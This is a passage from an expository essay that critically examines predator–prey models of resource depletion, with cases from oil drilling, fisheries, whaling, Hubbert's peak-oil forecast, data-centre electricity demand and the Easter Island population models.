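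Bardi and Lavacchi could not find figures for the capital used to extract oil in the lower 48 states, so they modelled exploration instead, using newly discovered oil in place of production and the number of exploratory wells, known as wildcats, in place of capital. Production in the lower 48 states had lagged discovery by about 35 years. The number of wildcats peaked later than discoveries, as the model requires, and the match was even clearer for Norway. When oil prices jumped in the 1970s, American companies drilled many more wildcats without a matching rise in discoveries, and drilling soon fell back. The equations cannot explain that spike because they do not include price. They also require discoveries to pay for new wells, although oil in the ground earns nothing. Bardi and Lavacchi answer that discoveries attract investors, which may be true, but investors also respond to expected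 prices.

Blair Fix adds a Canadian case in *Insights from the Lotka-Volterra Model* (2025), on the blog Economics from the Top Down. Conventional oil and gas production in Alberta peaked in 1998, and the number of active wells peaked shortly afterwards. Fix compares the shapes by eye and does not fit the equations. The two peaks come in the order the model predicts, but a well counts as active even when it produces very little, so old wells accumulate and the count can keep rising after output has fallen. The large companies also had another place to invest, and many moved north to Alberta's oil sands.

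### Fisheries

A fleet can catch fish so fast that their reproduction hardly matters. *Dynamic patterns of overexploitation in fisheries* (Perissi, Bardi and colleagues, 2017) applies the equations to four such cases and, unlike the 2009 paper, reports how well each curve fits. A score of 1 is a perfect fit, and a score of 0 means the model fits no better than a straight line.

| Case | Stand-in for capital | Fit to production | Fit to capital |
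|---|---|---|---|
| American whaling, 19th century | Tonnage of the fleet | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Californian sardine, from 1933 to the late 1950s | Number of boats | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Japan, all fish, from 1962 to about 2000 | Spending on wages, fuel, boats and equipment | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Iceland, all fish, 1905–2014 | Investment in fishing, from 1945 | 0.61 | 0.96 |

The sardine fishery is the clearest of these examples. Landings peaked at more than 790,000 tons in the 1936–37 season, and the number of boats, a direct measure of capital, peaked about ten years after the catch. By the 1970s, fishermen were landing less than 100 tons a year. The equations leave out ocean conditions, and Perissi and colleagues list climate among the other influences on fish stocks.

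Japan's catch began to decline around 1980. The fitted spending curve peaks after that, but the actual figures fluctuate and suggest an earlier peak, as Perissi and colleagues acknowledge. A fit can therefore score 0.92 and still get the lag between the peaks wrong, which is the feature that matters most.

Iceland has the best score for capital but is the weakest case. Perissi and colleagues set out to study fisheries without catch limits, but Iceland introduced individual quotas in 1984 and its catch peaked a few years later. A worse problem is that they measured capital by gross investment, the amount spent each year on new boats and equipment, rather than by the stock in use. In the equations, new capital per year is k₂CR, a fixed multiple of production, so investment should peak at the same time as the catch. In Iceland it peaked about ten years later, which, taken at face value, contradicts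 the model. The fit looks good only because Perissi and colleagues treated a yearly flow of spending as a stock.

They also cite British trawling, where fishing power kept increasing over a century while catches collapsed, and the world's catch, which has declined since the mid-1990s while the fleet's engine power has grown. Neither case has a peak in capital to compare with the peak in the catch, so both are consistent with only the first half of the cycle.

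### How much the second curve proves

Fitting the model to capital as well as production is a stricter test, because in the model capital cannot peak before production. Bardi and Lavacchi found that the model failed to fit cases without the right lag between the two peaks. This extra test is an advantage over the Hubbert curve, which makes no prediction about equipment.

The test is still not very demanding. A bell curve is roughly described by its date, height and width, so two curves give six numbers to match. The model has five adjustable numbers (three constants and two starting stocks), so the fit tests little beyond the order of the peaks. Both groups also found the fits very sensitive to the initial guesses.

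The order of the peaks has other explanations too. Ships and drilling rigs last for decades, and owners keep using them as long as they cover their running costs. New ones ordered in good years may arrive after production has started to fall. Capital can therefore peak after production even when the decline began because customers disappeared, a government restricted the catch or a cheaper competitor opened elsewhere. The lag is evidence that equipment lasts and that investment follows past profits, but it is much weaker evidence that depletion caused the decline.

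Output can also rise and fall for reasons unrelated to depletion. Russian oil production peaked in 1987, fell by nearly half after the Soviet Union collapsed, and took about three decades to recover. Fix treats the collapse as a sudden loss of predators, since much of the machinery stood idle. That works as a description, but anyone who had fitted the equations in the mid-1990s could have mistaken the effects of a political crisis for depletion.

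The choice of cases and measures adds to the doubt. Bardi and Lavacchi say they could fit only a very limited number of cases, mainly because they lacked figures on capital, but they do not list the ones that failed. Perissi and colleagues likewise present several cases that worked and do not claim that their survey is complete. Across the two papers, the stand-ins for capital are miners, ore, tonnage, wildcat wells, boats, total spending and new investment. There is a reason for each choice, but the researchers made it after looking at what data were available. With so many possible stand-ins, some are likely to peak at the right time by chance. All the models were also fitted to past data. A more convincing study would choose the industries and the measure of capital first, and then report every result.

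### Whales or kerosene?

Whaling is the case with the best-known rival explanation. In the nineteenth century it was close to pure open access, since anyone with a ship could hunt and nobody limited the total catch. Bardi and Lavacchi used figures for 1807–1876 published in 1878 by Alexander Starbuck, a historian of the American fishery. They added together the oil from sperm whales and right whales, the two main kinds that Americans hunted, and used the fleet's tonnage to measure capital. They did not need to include whale births in the model. Using the number of ships instead of tonnage gave very similar results.

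The lag is less certain than these fits suggest. An earlier paper, *Energy Prices and Resource Depletion* (Bardi, 2007), fitted a bell curve to the same oil figures and dated the peak to about 1846, the year the American fleet was largest. Production and capital may therefore have peaked at about the same time, which the equations do not allow.

The rival account is that whaling declined because whalers lost customers and backers, not because whales became scarce. The publisher's summary of *In Pursuit of Leviathan* (1997), an economic history of American whaling, attributes the collapse to changes in technology and market conditions. Producing kerosene from crude oil did not require voyages lasting several years. According to Financial History (2021), hunting whales went from expensive in the 1850s to pointless by the mid-1860s. Work on land also became more attractive. History News Network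 reports that American wages rose by a third between the 1860s and the 1880s, while the fleet shrank by 90% in the fifty years after 1846.

In the chapter *Natural Resources*, Davis, Gallman and Gleiter (1997) also checked whether there were enough whales left. They started from biologists' estimates that 1.8 to 2.4 million sperm whales lived outside the North Atlantic before large-scale hunting, then converted barrels of oil into whales killed. At 33.6 barrels per whale, and allowing for whales that escaped and died of their wounds, all the world's fleets killed about 236,000 sperm whales between 1805 and 1900. Other estimates of the yield per whale give 184,000 to 331,000. The total is therefore 8% to 18% of the original stock, spread over 96 years. Even in 1837, the best year, American ships took less than 0.5%.

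Davis and colleagues also checked the oil yield per sperm whale, which showed no trend between the 1820s and the early twentieth century. If hunting had thinned out the population, the yield should have dropped, because the survivors would have had more food and started breeding younger, making the average whale younger and smaller.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the equations. For 82% of a stock to survive a complete boom and bust, k₂R₀/k₃ must be about 1.1. Capital then grows at only a tenth of the rate at which it wears out, or 0.5% a year if ships last 20 years. That is far too slow for an industry whose output rose rapidly in the early nineteenth century. A faster boom would have killed a much larger fraction of the whales. The model can describe sperm whaling only if R is the number of whales that ships could find and catch at a profit, which may have been much smaller than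 the number in the sea. Whales may also have learned to avoid ships, as Starbuck thought, but this would lower k₁, which the model holds constant, and not R.

Bardi argues that kerosene came too late to have caused the peak in whale oil, since it reached the market in the 1860s, at least 15 years after that peak. Whalers also sold baleen, the stiff material from the mouths of right whales, for use in clothing. Baleen production peaked in 1849, about two decades before steel became widely available as a replacement, so steel came too late as well. Bardi also cites a 2004 study by the biologists Scott Baker and Phillip Clapham, which found large declines in whale populations during the nineteenth century, above all in right whales. Davis and colleagues concede that their own evidence is less complete for right whales and their relatives than for sperm whales.

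Prices help to separate the two explanations. The inflation-adjusted price of whale oil began to rise well before 1846. This alone is not evidence of scarcity, because growing demand for lamp oil would raise both price and production. But the smoothed price kept rising for about a decade after production started to fall. If buyers had been leaving, it should have dropped. Whaling must have become more expensive, and Starbuck describes longer voyages and costlier equipment. Bardi himself suggests that the price then levelled off because crude oil and steel had arrived.

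The dates therefore suggest that rising costs caused the peak and that kerosene was a major cause of the steep fall after 1860. Scarcity probably contributed to the rising costs, more for right whales than for sperm whales. Before kerosene, whale oil also competed with camphene, a lamp fuel made from turpentine, whose price kerosene had to match, according to Financial History. A single curve fitted to all of Starbuck's figures cannot separate these causes. The fit combines two kinds of whale and runs to 1876, so it attributes to depletion any effect kerosene had in the last fifteen years.

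### Energy returned on energy invested

Extracting oil takes energy. The energy return on energy invested is the energy a well or a whole industry delivers divided by the energy needed to build, run and dismantle it. At a ratio of 10, each barrel's worth of energy used yields ten barrels. Below 1, extraction uses more energy than it supplies.

The equations contain a similar ratio if R and C are both in units of energy. Bardi, Lavacchi and Yaxley (2011), in *Modelling EROEI and net energy in the exploitation of non renewable resources*, divide production, k₁CR, by the loss of capital, k₃C, which gives k₁R/k₃. The ratio falls in proportion to the resource stock, and fastest when production peaks. In the equations, extraction continues even when the ratio drops below 1. This can also happen in reality, for example if a government subsidises the fuel, or if people need liquid fuel and are willing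 to use natural gas to obtain it.

In 2021 Perissi, Lavacchi and Bardi changed the numerator to count only the energy that becomes new capital, so the ratio in the notation used here is k₂R/k₃. It equals 1 when capital peaks and 1 + k₁C/k₃, which is always greater than 1, when production peaks. In the worked example with k₃ = 0.2, the ratio starts at 5, falls to 2.7 at the production peak and reaches 1 at the capital peak. Production can therefore start to decline while extraction still yields an energy surplus.

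The two versions can differ greatly. Suppose that a fifth of the energy extracted goes into new capital and society uses the rest for heating, travel and other purposes. Then k₁ is five times k₂, and when the 2021 ratio is 1, the 2011 ratio is 5. At that point the industry has stopped growing, but it still delivers five times as much energy as it loses. When the 2021 ratio is below 1, capital is shrinking, but the industry may still deliver more energy than it loses.

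Neither version measures the energy return of a real oil industry well. For the lower 48 states, Bardi and colleagues obtained a lower value from the model than other researchers had found by adding up the energy used at each stage. They expected this, because the model treats all the energy as if the industry used it to produce more energy. The equations are more useful for finding relations between quantities. The 2023 paper derives one by ignoring wear in the early years of a boom. For a given rate of wear, the time until production peaks is inversely proportional to the initial energy return, so richer resources run down sooner. The formula is rough, giving 0.77 seconds for the mousetraps instead of about 1.2.

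Nakaya and Matsushima (2025) make the most ambitious use of the ratio in *Oil Peak and the Decline of Net Energy*, where they apply the model to all the world's oil. They fitted it to data from 1965 to 2012, a period in which they estimate that recoverable oil fell from 4.59 to 3.47 trillion barrels. In the model's projection to 2100, production peaks around 2041, when 37.5% of all recoverable oil has been extracted, and capital peaks in 2081. The energy return, which accounts for the energy needed to transport and use the oil, declines from about 2.5 in 1965 to 2.0 in 2010 and falls below 1 in 2081. Nakaya and Matsushima conclude that oil will then no longer supply net energy to society.

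That conclusion doesn't follow, because they use the 2021 ratio. In their model, the energy that goes to the rest of the economy leaves the system directly and isn't counted in the ratio's numerator. A ratio of 1 in 2081 means only that reinvestment just covers the wear on the oil industry and on the vehicles and roads that use its products. Their second indicator, an entropy ratio meant to show whether oil helps maintain social order, is one minus the energy return, so it adds no independent evidence.

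The forty years between the two peaks are calculated from the equations, not observed, because Nakaya and Matsushima's data end before either peak. They had no direct figures for the world's oil capital, so they estimated the energy that producers use each year and added 64% of that year's oil production for transport and use, a share taken from a study of the United States. Most of their capital estimate therefore rises and falls with production because it is calculated from production. Changing any one constant by 10% moves the capital peak by about 10 to 20 years. They also assume that society runs on oil alone, although oil supplied only 35–50% of the world's primary energy between 1965 and 2010. They expect that including other fuels would slow the depletion and postpone the date.

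## Resources whose size depends on prices, rules and technique

In the extraction equations, the resource stock R can only shrink, because companies take part of it each year. In practice, the usable stock also grows when companies invent better drills or when higher prices make difficult deposits worth extracting.

### Existing and recoverable resources

Geology determines how much oil is in the ground, but the amount companies can recover also depends on price and equipment, and is usually much smaller. Hubbert (1956), in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, estimated that the methods of the time recovered only about a third of the oil underground. If engineers raised that share to a half, the recoverable stock would grow by 50% without any new discoveries.

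Estimates of the world's coal changed even more. Early surveys gave a total of about 6,000 billion tonnes. Geologists cut this to about 5,000 billion by leaving out beds that were too thin or too deep to mine, and then to 2,500 billion by allowing for the loss of half the remainder in mining, although the amount of coal in the ground was the same.

Forecasting oil production requires an estimate of the recoverable amount, which depends on people's tools and on what they will pay. In 1949 the American geologist A. I. Levorsen told a United Nations conference that an undiscovered oil pool exists "only as an idea in the mind of the geologist". Hubbert objected that nobody's opinion affects the size of the ultimate resource. Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, recounts the exchange and sides with Levorsen, but the two men were talking about different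 quantities, and Hubbert's objection is correct for oil in the ground.

The equations contain part of this distinction. In the earlier worked example with k₃ = 0.6, equipment wore out so quickly that the industry closed with 31% of the resource still in the ground. Suppose the price doubles while equipment costs stay the same. If companies reinvest the same share of their revenue, each barrel pays for twice as much equipment, so k₂ doubles and the recoverable share rises from 69% to 96%. But k₂ is a constant, so the modeller has to assume one price for the whole history of the industry.

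### Hubbert's forecast for the United States

Hubbert was a geologist at Shell when he presented his forecast to an oil industry meeting in San Antonio in March 1956. He reasoned that production starts at zero and must end at zero, and that the area under the production curve equals all the oil that companies will ever extract. He drew the curve on a grid in which each rectangle stood for 25 billion barrels. He assumed a total of 150 billion barrels, so the curve had to cover six rectangles, and past US production already filled slightly more than two.

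Production was still rising, so the peak had to come after 1956. It couldn't come much later, because too little oil would be left for a gradual decline. Hubbert put it at about 1965. He then added 50 billion barrels to his estimate of the total, as much as eight fields the size of East Texas, and the peak moved only to about 1970.

The weak point of Hubbert's forecast was its estimate of the total recoverable oil. He started from an estimate of 110 billion barrels under American land, which the oil geologist L. G. Weeks had based on the production methods of about 1948. Hubbert raised it to 130 billion, partly because recovery had improved since then, and added 20 billion for oil under the sea. Better technique had therefore enlarged the resource within eight years. Hubbert expected technique to keep improving, but thought this would slow the decline after the peak without delaying the peak.

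Production did peak in 1970. The peak was higher than he had expected, at 3.5 billion barrels a year instead of 3 billion, as Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away* points out. A decline of 38 years followed, and then production recovered:

| Year | US crude oil production (billion barrels) |
|---|---|
| 1955 | 2.4 |
| 1970 | 3.5 |
| 2008 | 1.8 |
| 2018 | 4.0 |
| 2019 | 4.5 |
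| 2025 | 5.0 |

The last figure is equivalent to the 13.7 million barrels a day reported in the US Energy Information Administration's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026). The agency expects 13.8 million in 2026. By 2021 Americans had extracted 239 billion barrels in total, 39 billion more than Hubbert's higher estimate.

The new oil came from shale and other rock so dense that oil hardly flows through it. Drillers learned to turn the borehole sideways along the rock layer and crack the rock with high-pressure liquid. This oil was in the ground in 1956, but Hubbert's total covered only what existing methods could extract.

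Hubbert had described a similar reversal in the same paper. Oil production in Illinois rose after 1905 but soon declined, because prospectors depended on rock exposed at the surface and glacial debris covers most of the state. Prospectors began using seismographs in 1937, and production reached a second peak in 1940, about four times as high as the first by Deming's estimate. Hubbert expected a third round of discoveries in Illinois, but he drew a single peak for the country as a whole.

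Deming concludes that the theory was flawed from the beginning, but much of the article is about Hubbert's politics, which are irrelevant. The Illinois example is a better argument. Still, the higher of Hubbert's two curves placed the peak in the right year, 14 years in advance, and matched the direction of production for almost four decades afterwards. His opponents were correct that technique would enlarge the total, but some of their estimates are still far from confirmed. A table in Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament* includes a 1962 letter from Vincent McKelvey of the US Geological Survey that implied a total of 885 to 1,000 billion barrels. By 2021 the United States had produced about a quarter of that.

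Price can change the outlook for oil production much faster than technique can. In January 2026, EIA (2026) expected American production to fall to 13.3 million barrels a day in 2027. The rock held practically the same amount of oil in July, but by then, according to JPT's *US crude output hits new high in 2025* (2026), EIA had raised its 2027 forecast to 14.2 million, citing higher prices and more productive shale wells. American crude averaged $65 a barrel in 2025 and $84 in the first eight months of 2026. Companies in the two main parts of the Permian, the shale region that produces about half of the country's oil, reported needing $63 and $69 a barrel to cover their costs.

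The number of rigs is an unreliable guide too. Oil & Gas Journal's *US crude output sets new record in 2025, Permian leads growth* reports that production rose by 3% that year while the number of active rigs in the lower 48 states fell by 5%. If rigs are the predators, output per predator rose by about 8%. The comparison is rough, since much of the oil came from wells drilled earlier, but output per rig must fall in a model with a fixed k₁ and a shrinking stock.

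### A second pulse, added by hand

Blair Fix, on Economics from the Top Down, reproduces the shale boom by changing the resource stock during a simulation. The simulated predators are bacteria in a dish with a fixed supply of food. In one run, a scientist quadruples the food before the bacteria have multiplied. In another, the scientist quadruples the remaining food after consumption has peaked.

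In the earlier worked example with k₃ = 0.2, production peaks at 0.19 if nothing is added to the stock. If the stock quadruples at time 1, when there are only 0.02 units of capital, production still goes through a single pulse, much as if the larger stock had been there from the start. Fix writes that "not much happens" in this case, which is true of the pulse's shape and of the moments just after the addition. But production now peaks at about 3.65, because the extra resource also supports much more capital.

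Now suppose the addition comes at time 7.6, when capital is at its peak and 0.2 units of the resource are left. Quadrupling the remainder adds only 0.6 units, but production jumps from 0.10 to 0.39, twice the first peak, because a large stock of equipment is already in place to use the new supply. The second pulse is also shorter, with production staying above half its peak for 1.7 units of time, compared with 4.6 for an uninterrupted first pulse.

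American oil production, like the second run, had a second peak higher than the first, but the mechanism fits less well. In the simulation, the surviving predators eat the new food at once, whereas American production took ten years to climb from its low point to above the 1970 level. Existing wells in ordinary oil fields could not reach the shale, so companies had to drill new ones. Fix expects the second boom to be brief but declines to predict when it will peak, having already made one wrong prediction.

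Nobody could have forecast shale with this simulation either, because the modeller chooses when to add the resource and how much to add, and the equations only calculate what happens next. In 2000, a forecaster would have had to know when horizontal drilling and fracturing would become profitable and how much oil they would release. Once the production curve is known, anyone can choose those two numbers to match it, and could fit a third peak by adding two more.

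### Prices, substitutes and outside money

Bardi and Lavacchi concede that their model leaves out the rest of the economy. They write that adding prices would make it similar to the "cheese slicer", a model by Charles Hall and colleagues in which an economy divides its output between producing energy, necessities and luxuries. As extraction gets harder, energy becomes more expensive, and people give up luxuries to pay for it. High prices therefore support production until people refuse to give up any more, and then production falls. Bardi and Lavacchi's extraction equations do not include customers, so they leave out this response to prices.

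The models also include only one resource, although Bardi and Lavacchi mention that companies may use others, such as coal, to extract oil. Substitutes can also end an industry before its resource runs short. The production of anthracite, a hard coal, in Pennsylvania followed a nearly symmetric Hubbert curve, although plenty of anthracite remains. McCabe, a critic of Hubbert's method whom Deming cites, attributes the decline to falling demand. A forecaster who fitted the curve to production would have underestimated the size of the resource, even though the production figures were right.

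Bardi and Lavacchi treat outside money and better technique the same way, because using capital more efficiently is equivalent to having more of it. They think a later peak or a lopsided curve doesn't change the model's basic features.

That holds for improvements that speed up extraction from the same stock, such as a rig that drills twice as fast. Shale is a counterexample, because more of the old rigs would not have made its oil flow. A second peak higher than the first is also a bigger departure from a bell curve than mere asymmetry. Bardi and Lavacchi published their paper in 2009, the year American production began to recover.

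### Open access and quotas

In the equations, predators take as much as their numbers and the remaining stock allow. Economists have found that people do the same when anyone can use a resource. In 1954 the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon traced overfishing to this open access. Nobody owns the fish, so a crew that leaves some in the sea only leaves them for somebody else.

Suppose that with n boats in a bay, each boat lands 30 − n tonnes of fish a season, and that running a boat for the season costs as much as 10 tonnes of fish sell for. New boats keep arriving as long as they can make a profit, until there are 20 boats and each lands 10 tonnes, just covering its costs. A single owner of the bay would maximize profit by sending out only 10 boats. These would land 20 tonnes each, so the total catch would be the same 200 tonnes at half the cost.

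Vernon Smith's 1968 paper *Economics of Production from Natural Resources* added the element of time. Boats enter the fishery while it is profitable and leave when it makes a loss. If the fleet C changes in proportion to its total profit, then

C' = δC(pk₁R − w)

where p is the price of fish, w is the cost of running a unit of capital and δ is the speed at which owners respond. Multiplied out, this is the capital equation of the extraction model, with k₂ = δpk₁ and k₃ = δw. Price and cost were inside the constants all along. The derivation also indicates where the model should fail, because it depends on anyone being free to enter.

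The halibut fishery of British Columbia is a useful test because its rules changed within a few years. An international commission had long limited the total catch, and in 1979 Canada limited the number of licensed boats to 435. Crews still raced for fish, because each could keep whatever it caught before the fleet reached the limit. Owners invested in catching fish faster, and the season shrank from 65 days in 1980 to six in 1990. In 1991 the government gave each boat a quota, its own share of the catch. The season lengthened to about eight months, fewer boats went out, and crews could sell more of their halibut fresh, at a better price. Grafton, Squires and Fox (2000), in *Private Property and Economic Efficiency*, found that gains in efficiency could take several years to appear and that restrictions on trading quotas held them back.

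The individual quotas helped the fishing business more than the fish stock. The limit on the total catch was already in place before them, and Pacific halibut still declined from the late 1990s, partly because the fish were growing more slowly. But the model fails when the limit is binding, because a regulator then sets the catch. The catch no longer equals k₁CR, and doubling the fleet doesn't change it. Fix accepts this for oil as well, writing that the model would have "nothing to say" if a government used drilling quotas to keep production constant.

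### Data centres on a shared grid

Data centres, which house the computers that run artificial intelligence (AI) and other online services, used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. The International Energy Agency's summary *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that they will use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. That would be about 3% of the world's electricity consumption, but data centres cluster in a few places, where they compete with households and factories for power.

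Power stations generate electricity as customers use it, so users do not draw down a stock as they do with oil. The competition form therefore fits electricity better than the predator–prey form. The shared carrying capacity is the most power the grid can deliver at one time.

The record for power use at any one time in Texas is 85 gigawatts. By December 2024, large new customers had applied to connect about 63 gigawatts, and around three quarters of them were data centres. By January 2026, applications exceeded 230 gigawatts, according to the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026). If the carrying capacity stayed near 85 gigawatts, the newcomers would have to stop growing or push out existing customers. Traders evidently didn't expect this, since in March 2026 the price of Texas power for delivery up to 2030 was fairly flat from year to year. One reason is that many of the applications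 will never become data centres. The IEA cautions that few contracts are traded so far ahead, so their prices are an imperfect guide.

Another reason is new generation, which the equations have no term for. Developers have applied to connect 225 gigawatts of wind and solar power and 57 gigawatts of gas power to the Texas grid. The gas total is twice what it was in April 2025. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports that the IEA expects world electricity consumption to grow by about 1,100 terawatt-hours a year. Renewable generation alone should grow by about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's summary, *IEA 2026 electricity report*.

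New supply takes time, however. A company can build a data centre in one to two years, but it may wait two or three years for a transformer, about five for a gas turbine and five to ten for a grid connection. A local limit can therefore be almost fixed for a few years, and the competition form describes that period reasonably well.

Efficiency is a second problem, because the equations assume that each user needs a constant amount of the shared supply. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, yet data centres built for AI used 50% more electricity in 2025. They would have completed at least 15 times as many tasks if the mix had stayed the same, but it shifted towards video and software agents that work through many steps, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a short text answer. Cheaper computing also attracts more use.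 A coefficient estimated from one year's electricity bills could therefore be much too high or too low the next year.

Price also changes how users affect one another. PJM, which runs the grid around Virginia's large data centre cluster, holds auctions to pay power stations to be available in future years. In the two most recent auctions, the price reached the maximum regulators allow. The market's independent monitor named expected data centres as a major cause, although delays in connecting new power stations and changes to the auction rules also contributed. On a grid with spare capacity, new customers can lower prices, because they share the fixed costs of wires and power stations. The IEA compared American states and several other countries between 2019 and 2024 and found no clear relation between growth in demand and retail prices, though such averages can hide local increases. The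 interaction coefficient between data centres and households may therefore be negative in one place and positive in another, as it was at different times for Gause's two species of *Paramecium*.

Finally, users need permission. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and has since invited applications for only 200 megawatts. Ireland increasingly requires large new users to locate next to power generation. In the United States, concerns about local effects helped block or delay 20 projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025.

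Rules can also raise the limit. The IEA calculates that existing power systems would have room for all the data centres it expects by 2035 if the centres could reduce their demand during 0.1% to 1% of the hours in a year (9 to 88 hours). The same wires and power stations can therefore have very different carrying capacities, depending on what customers have agreed to.

### When a limit is only postponed

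Bardi and Lavacchi reply that outside capital and better technique only put off the peak, and simple arithmetic supports them. Hubbert calculated that 2,500 billion tonnes of coal would last 1,250 years at the consumption of the 1950s. If consumption instead grew by 4.3% a year, as world coal production had earlier, the same coal would last about 95 years. Doubling the amount of coal would add only 16 more. As long as consumption keeps growing by a constant percentage, even an enormous discovery does little to delay exhaustion.

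The argument requires a resource that does not renew itself, demand that keeps growing and no adequate substitute. It does not apply to Pennsylvania's anthracite, because demand did not keep growing, or to halibut, because they renew themselves. A fleet that catches fewer halibut than the stock can replace may continue indefinitely, while a quota on oil only spreads the same barrels over more years. Solar and wind power use up no fuel, although land, metals and permits limit how fast they can grow.

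Even where the conditions hold, they don't determine when the decline will come. American oil production must decline eventually, but that was equally true in 1970, and production is now more than 40% higher.

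## Human populations as predators: the Easter Island models

Some researchers have applied the predator–prey equations to whole societies, with people as the predators and the land that feeds them as the prey. Their best-known case is Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, a Pacific island of about 164 square kilometres, more than 1,900 kilometres from the nearest other inhabited island. The Rapanui, its Polynesian inhabitants, carved giant stone statues. Palm forest once covered the island, but when Dutch ships arrived in 1722, it had no trees left that were large enough to help move a statue.

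In *The Simple Economics of Easter Island* (1998), the economists Brander and Taylor set out to explain the history that most archaeologists then accepted. In that account, a few dozen settlers arrived around the year 400 and prospered by cutting down the forest. The population reached about 10,000 by 1400, when the palms ran out. Hunger and war followed, and about 3,000 people were left in 1722.

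### The Brander–Taylor equations

Write S for the resource stock, here the forest and soil together, and L for the number of people. Then

S' = rS(1 − S/K) − αβLS

L' = φαβLS − mL

The first term is logistic regrowth, so this prey recovers, unlike oil. Each islander spends a fraction β of the working day harvesting, which includes farming and fishing from wooden canoes, and the rest on other things, such as houses and statues. A full-time harvester collects αS per decade, so the total harvest is αβLS. The model assumes open access.

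In the second equation, as in Malthus, people have more surviving children when they eat more. The coefficient φ converts the harvest per person into population growth, and m is the rate at which the population would shrink with nothing to harvest. The model has the classic predator–prey form, except that the prey grows logistically, which damps the cycles.

Brander and Taylor measured time in decades and chose these values:

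| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| K | Largest possible stock, also the starting stock | 12,000 units |
| r | Regrowth rate of a small stock | 0.04 |
| α | Harvesting productivity | 0.00001 |
| β | Share of labour spent on harvesting | 0.4 |
| φ | Response of population growth to food | 4 |
| m | Rate of decline without the resource | 0.1 |
| L at the start | Settlers | 40 |

In the simulation, the settlers hardly affect the forest for 300 years. The population then grows quickly and reaches about 10,000 around 1300, some 900 years after the landing. The resource stock is at its lowest about 250 years later. The simulated population falls to 3,800 by 1722, compared with a historical estimate of 3,000, and to 3,400 by 1774, when James Cook's expedition estimated 2,000.

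Two features of the model fit less well. The simulated stock starts to recover around 1500, but the palm forest never came back. The simulated islanders also spend 60% of their labour on other goods however hungry they are, so the model cannot explain why the real islanders stopped carving statues.

### Why slow regrowth produces overshoot

The resource stock and the human population both stay constant when S = m/(φαβ), which is 6,250 units, and L = (r/αβ)(1 − S/K), which is about 4,790 people. As in the classic equations, the prey's growth rate r affects the equilibrium number of predators but not of prey.

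The settlers find 12,000 units of forest and soil, 5,750 more than the final stock. At the final stock, the resource grows back by only 120 units per decade, so the surplus equals 480 years of regrowth. While it lasts, it can feed far more people than regrowth alone. If the growth rate r is 0.35 instead of 0.04, the same surplus equals only 55 years of regrowth, and the population barely overshoots.

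| | Base case | Faster regrowth (r = 0.35) | Better harvesting (α doubled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest population | about 10,000 | 42,245 | about 21,600 |
| Final population | 4,790 | 41,927 | 3,700 |
| Final stock | 6,250 | 6,250 | 3,125 |

Brander and Taylor argued that other large Polynesian islands had not collapsed because their palms grew faster. Easter Island's palm needs 40 to 60 years to bear fruit, while the common palms elsewhere in Polynesia need seven to ten. They converted these ages into regrowth rates by a method they called "plausible but very rough", but noted that even if the regrowth rate, r, were 0.15 or 0.2, the decline would be too small for archaeologists to see. The model may also explain why twelve islands that Polynesians had once settled were empty before Europeans came. Most of them are small, and in the model the population always dies out if the resource's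 carrying capacity, K, is below 6,250.

The palm's slow growth may also help explain why nobody stopped the felling. Islanders who survived infancy typically lived for about 30 years, and the forest would have shrunk by at most 5% in that time. Anyone who planted a palm would probably have died before it bore fruit.

### What better tools do

If the islanders invent an axe or a fishing net that doubles α, they eat better at first and the population grows about three times as fast. It reaches more than twice the peak it would have reached with the old tools, but then falls to a lower final level than it would have with them. The final resource stock is also half as large.

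Better tools can raise the final population only while the final stock is above K/2, the level at which the stock regrows fastest. In the base case, the final stock is 6,250 and K/2 is 6,000, so a 4% improvement in tools brings the population to its maximum of 4,800. Any further improvement lowers the population. The final harvest per person is m/φ, which doesn't depend on tools because population growth uses up the whole gain.

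That result depends on people having more children when they are better off. Brander and Taylor point out that the opposite happens in rich modern societies, and that a model of the modern world would also need continuing technical progress. They still suggest that similar models might help explain the decline of the Maya and the civil war in Rwanda.

### Counting gardens from space

Archaeologists have tried to estimate how many people the island could feed. After clearing the palms, the Rapanui grew sweet potatoes and other crops in rock gardens, where stones on or in the soil kept it moist, sheltered the plants and released minerals. An earlier satellite survey estimated that these gardens covered between 4.9 and 21.1 square kilometres, but it often misclassified roads and lava flows as gardens.

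In *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis* (2024), Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues repeated the survey with short-wave infrared images, which distinguish better between minerals and between wet and dry ground. They trained a computer model on 224 places identified on foot, 40 of them rock gardens, and held back a fifth of the data to check it. The best version classified about 82% correctly, compared with about 60% for the earlier survey. They then removed obvious errors by hand, which left 0.76 square kilometres of gardens.

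They then calculated how many people the gardens could feed on sweet potatoes. The maximum was 3,901, and the average over different soils and planting schedules was about 2,000. Adding 50% for seafood and other crops gave about 3,000 people, the number early European visitors had reported.

This agreement seems to result from a unit conversion error. An area of 0.76 square kilometres is 76 hectares, but the population table uses 760. With 76 hectares, the maximum is about 390 people, and the final estimate drops from 3,000 to 300. That is far too low, since visitors in the eighteenth century estimated between 1,500 and 3,000 islanders. Most of the food must have come from outside the surviving rock gardens, so we cannot calculate the maximum population from their area.

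The survey still removes the support for a much larger estimate of more than 16,000 people, which assumed over 3,100 hectares of rock gardens. It does not show that the population was always small. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that building and modern farming have destroyed some gardens and that the smallest ones do not appear in the images. They also note that the Rapanui may not have used all the gardens at the same time.

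Radiocarbon dates are another indicator of population, on the assumption that more people leave behind more datable material. Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from them. *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society* uses 244 dates from 95 sites, and its title still refers to the collapse as real. DiNapoli, Crema and colleagues (2021), in *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience*, compared several population models with such dates and found no collapse. Three of those researchers also worked on the garden survey, so the survey and the 2021 study do not come from independent teams.

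### Fifteen genomes

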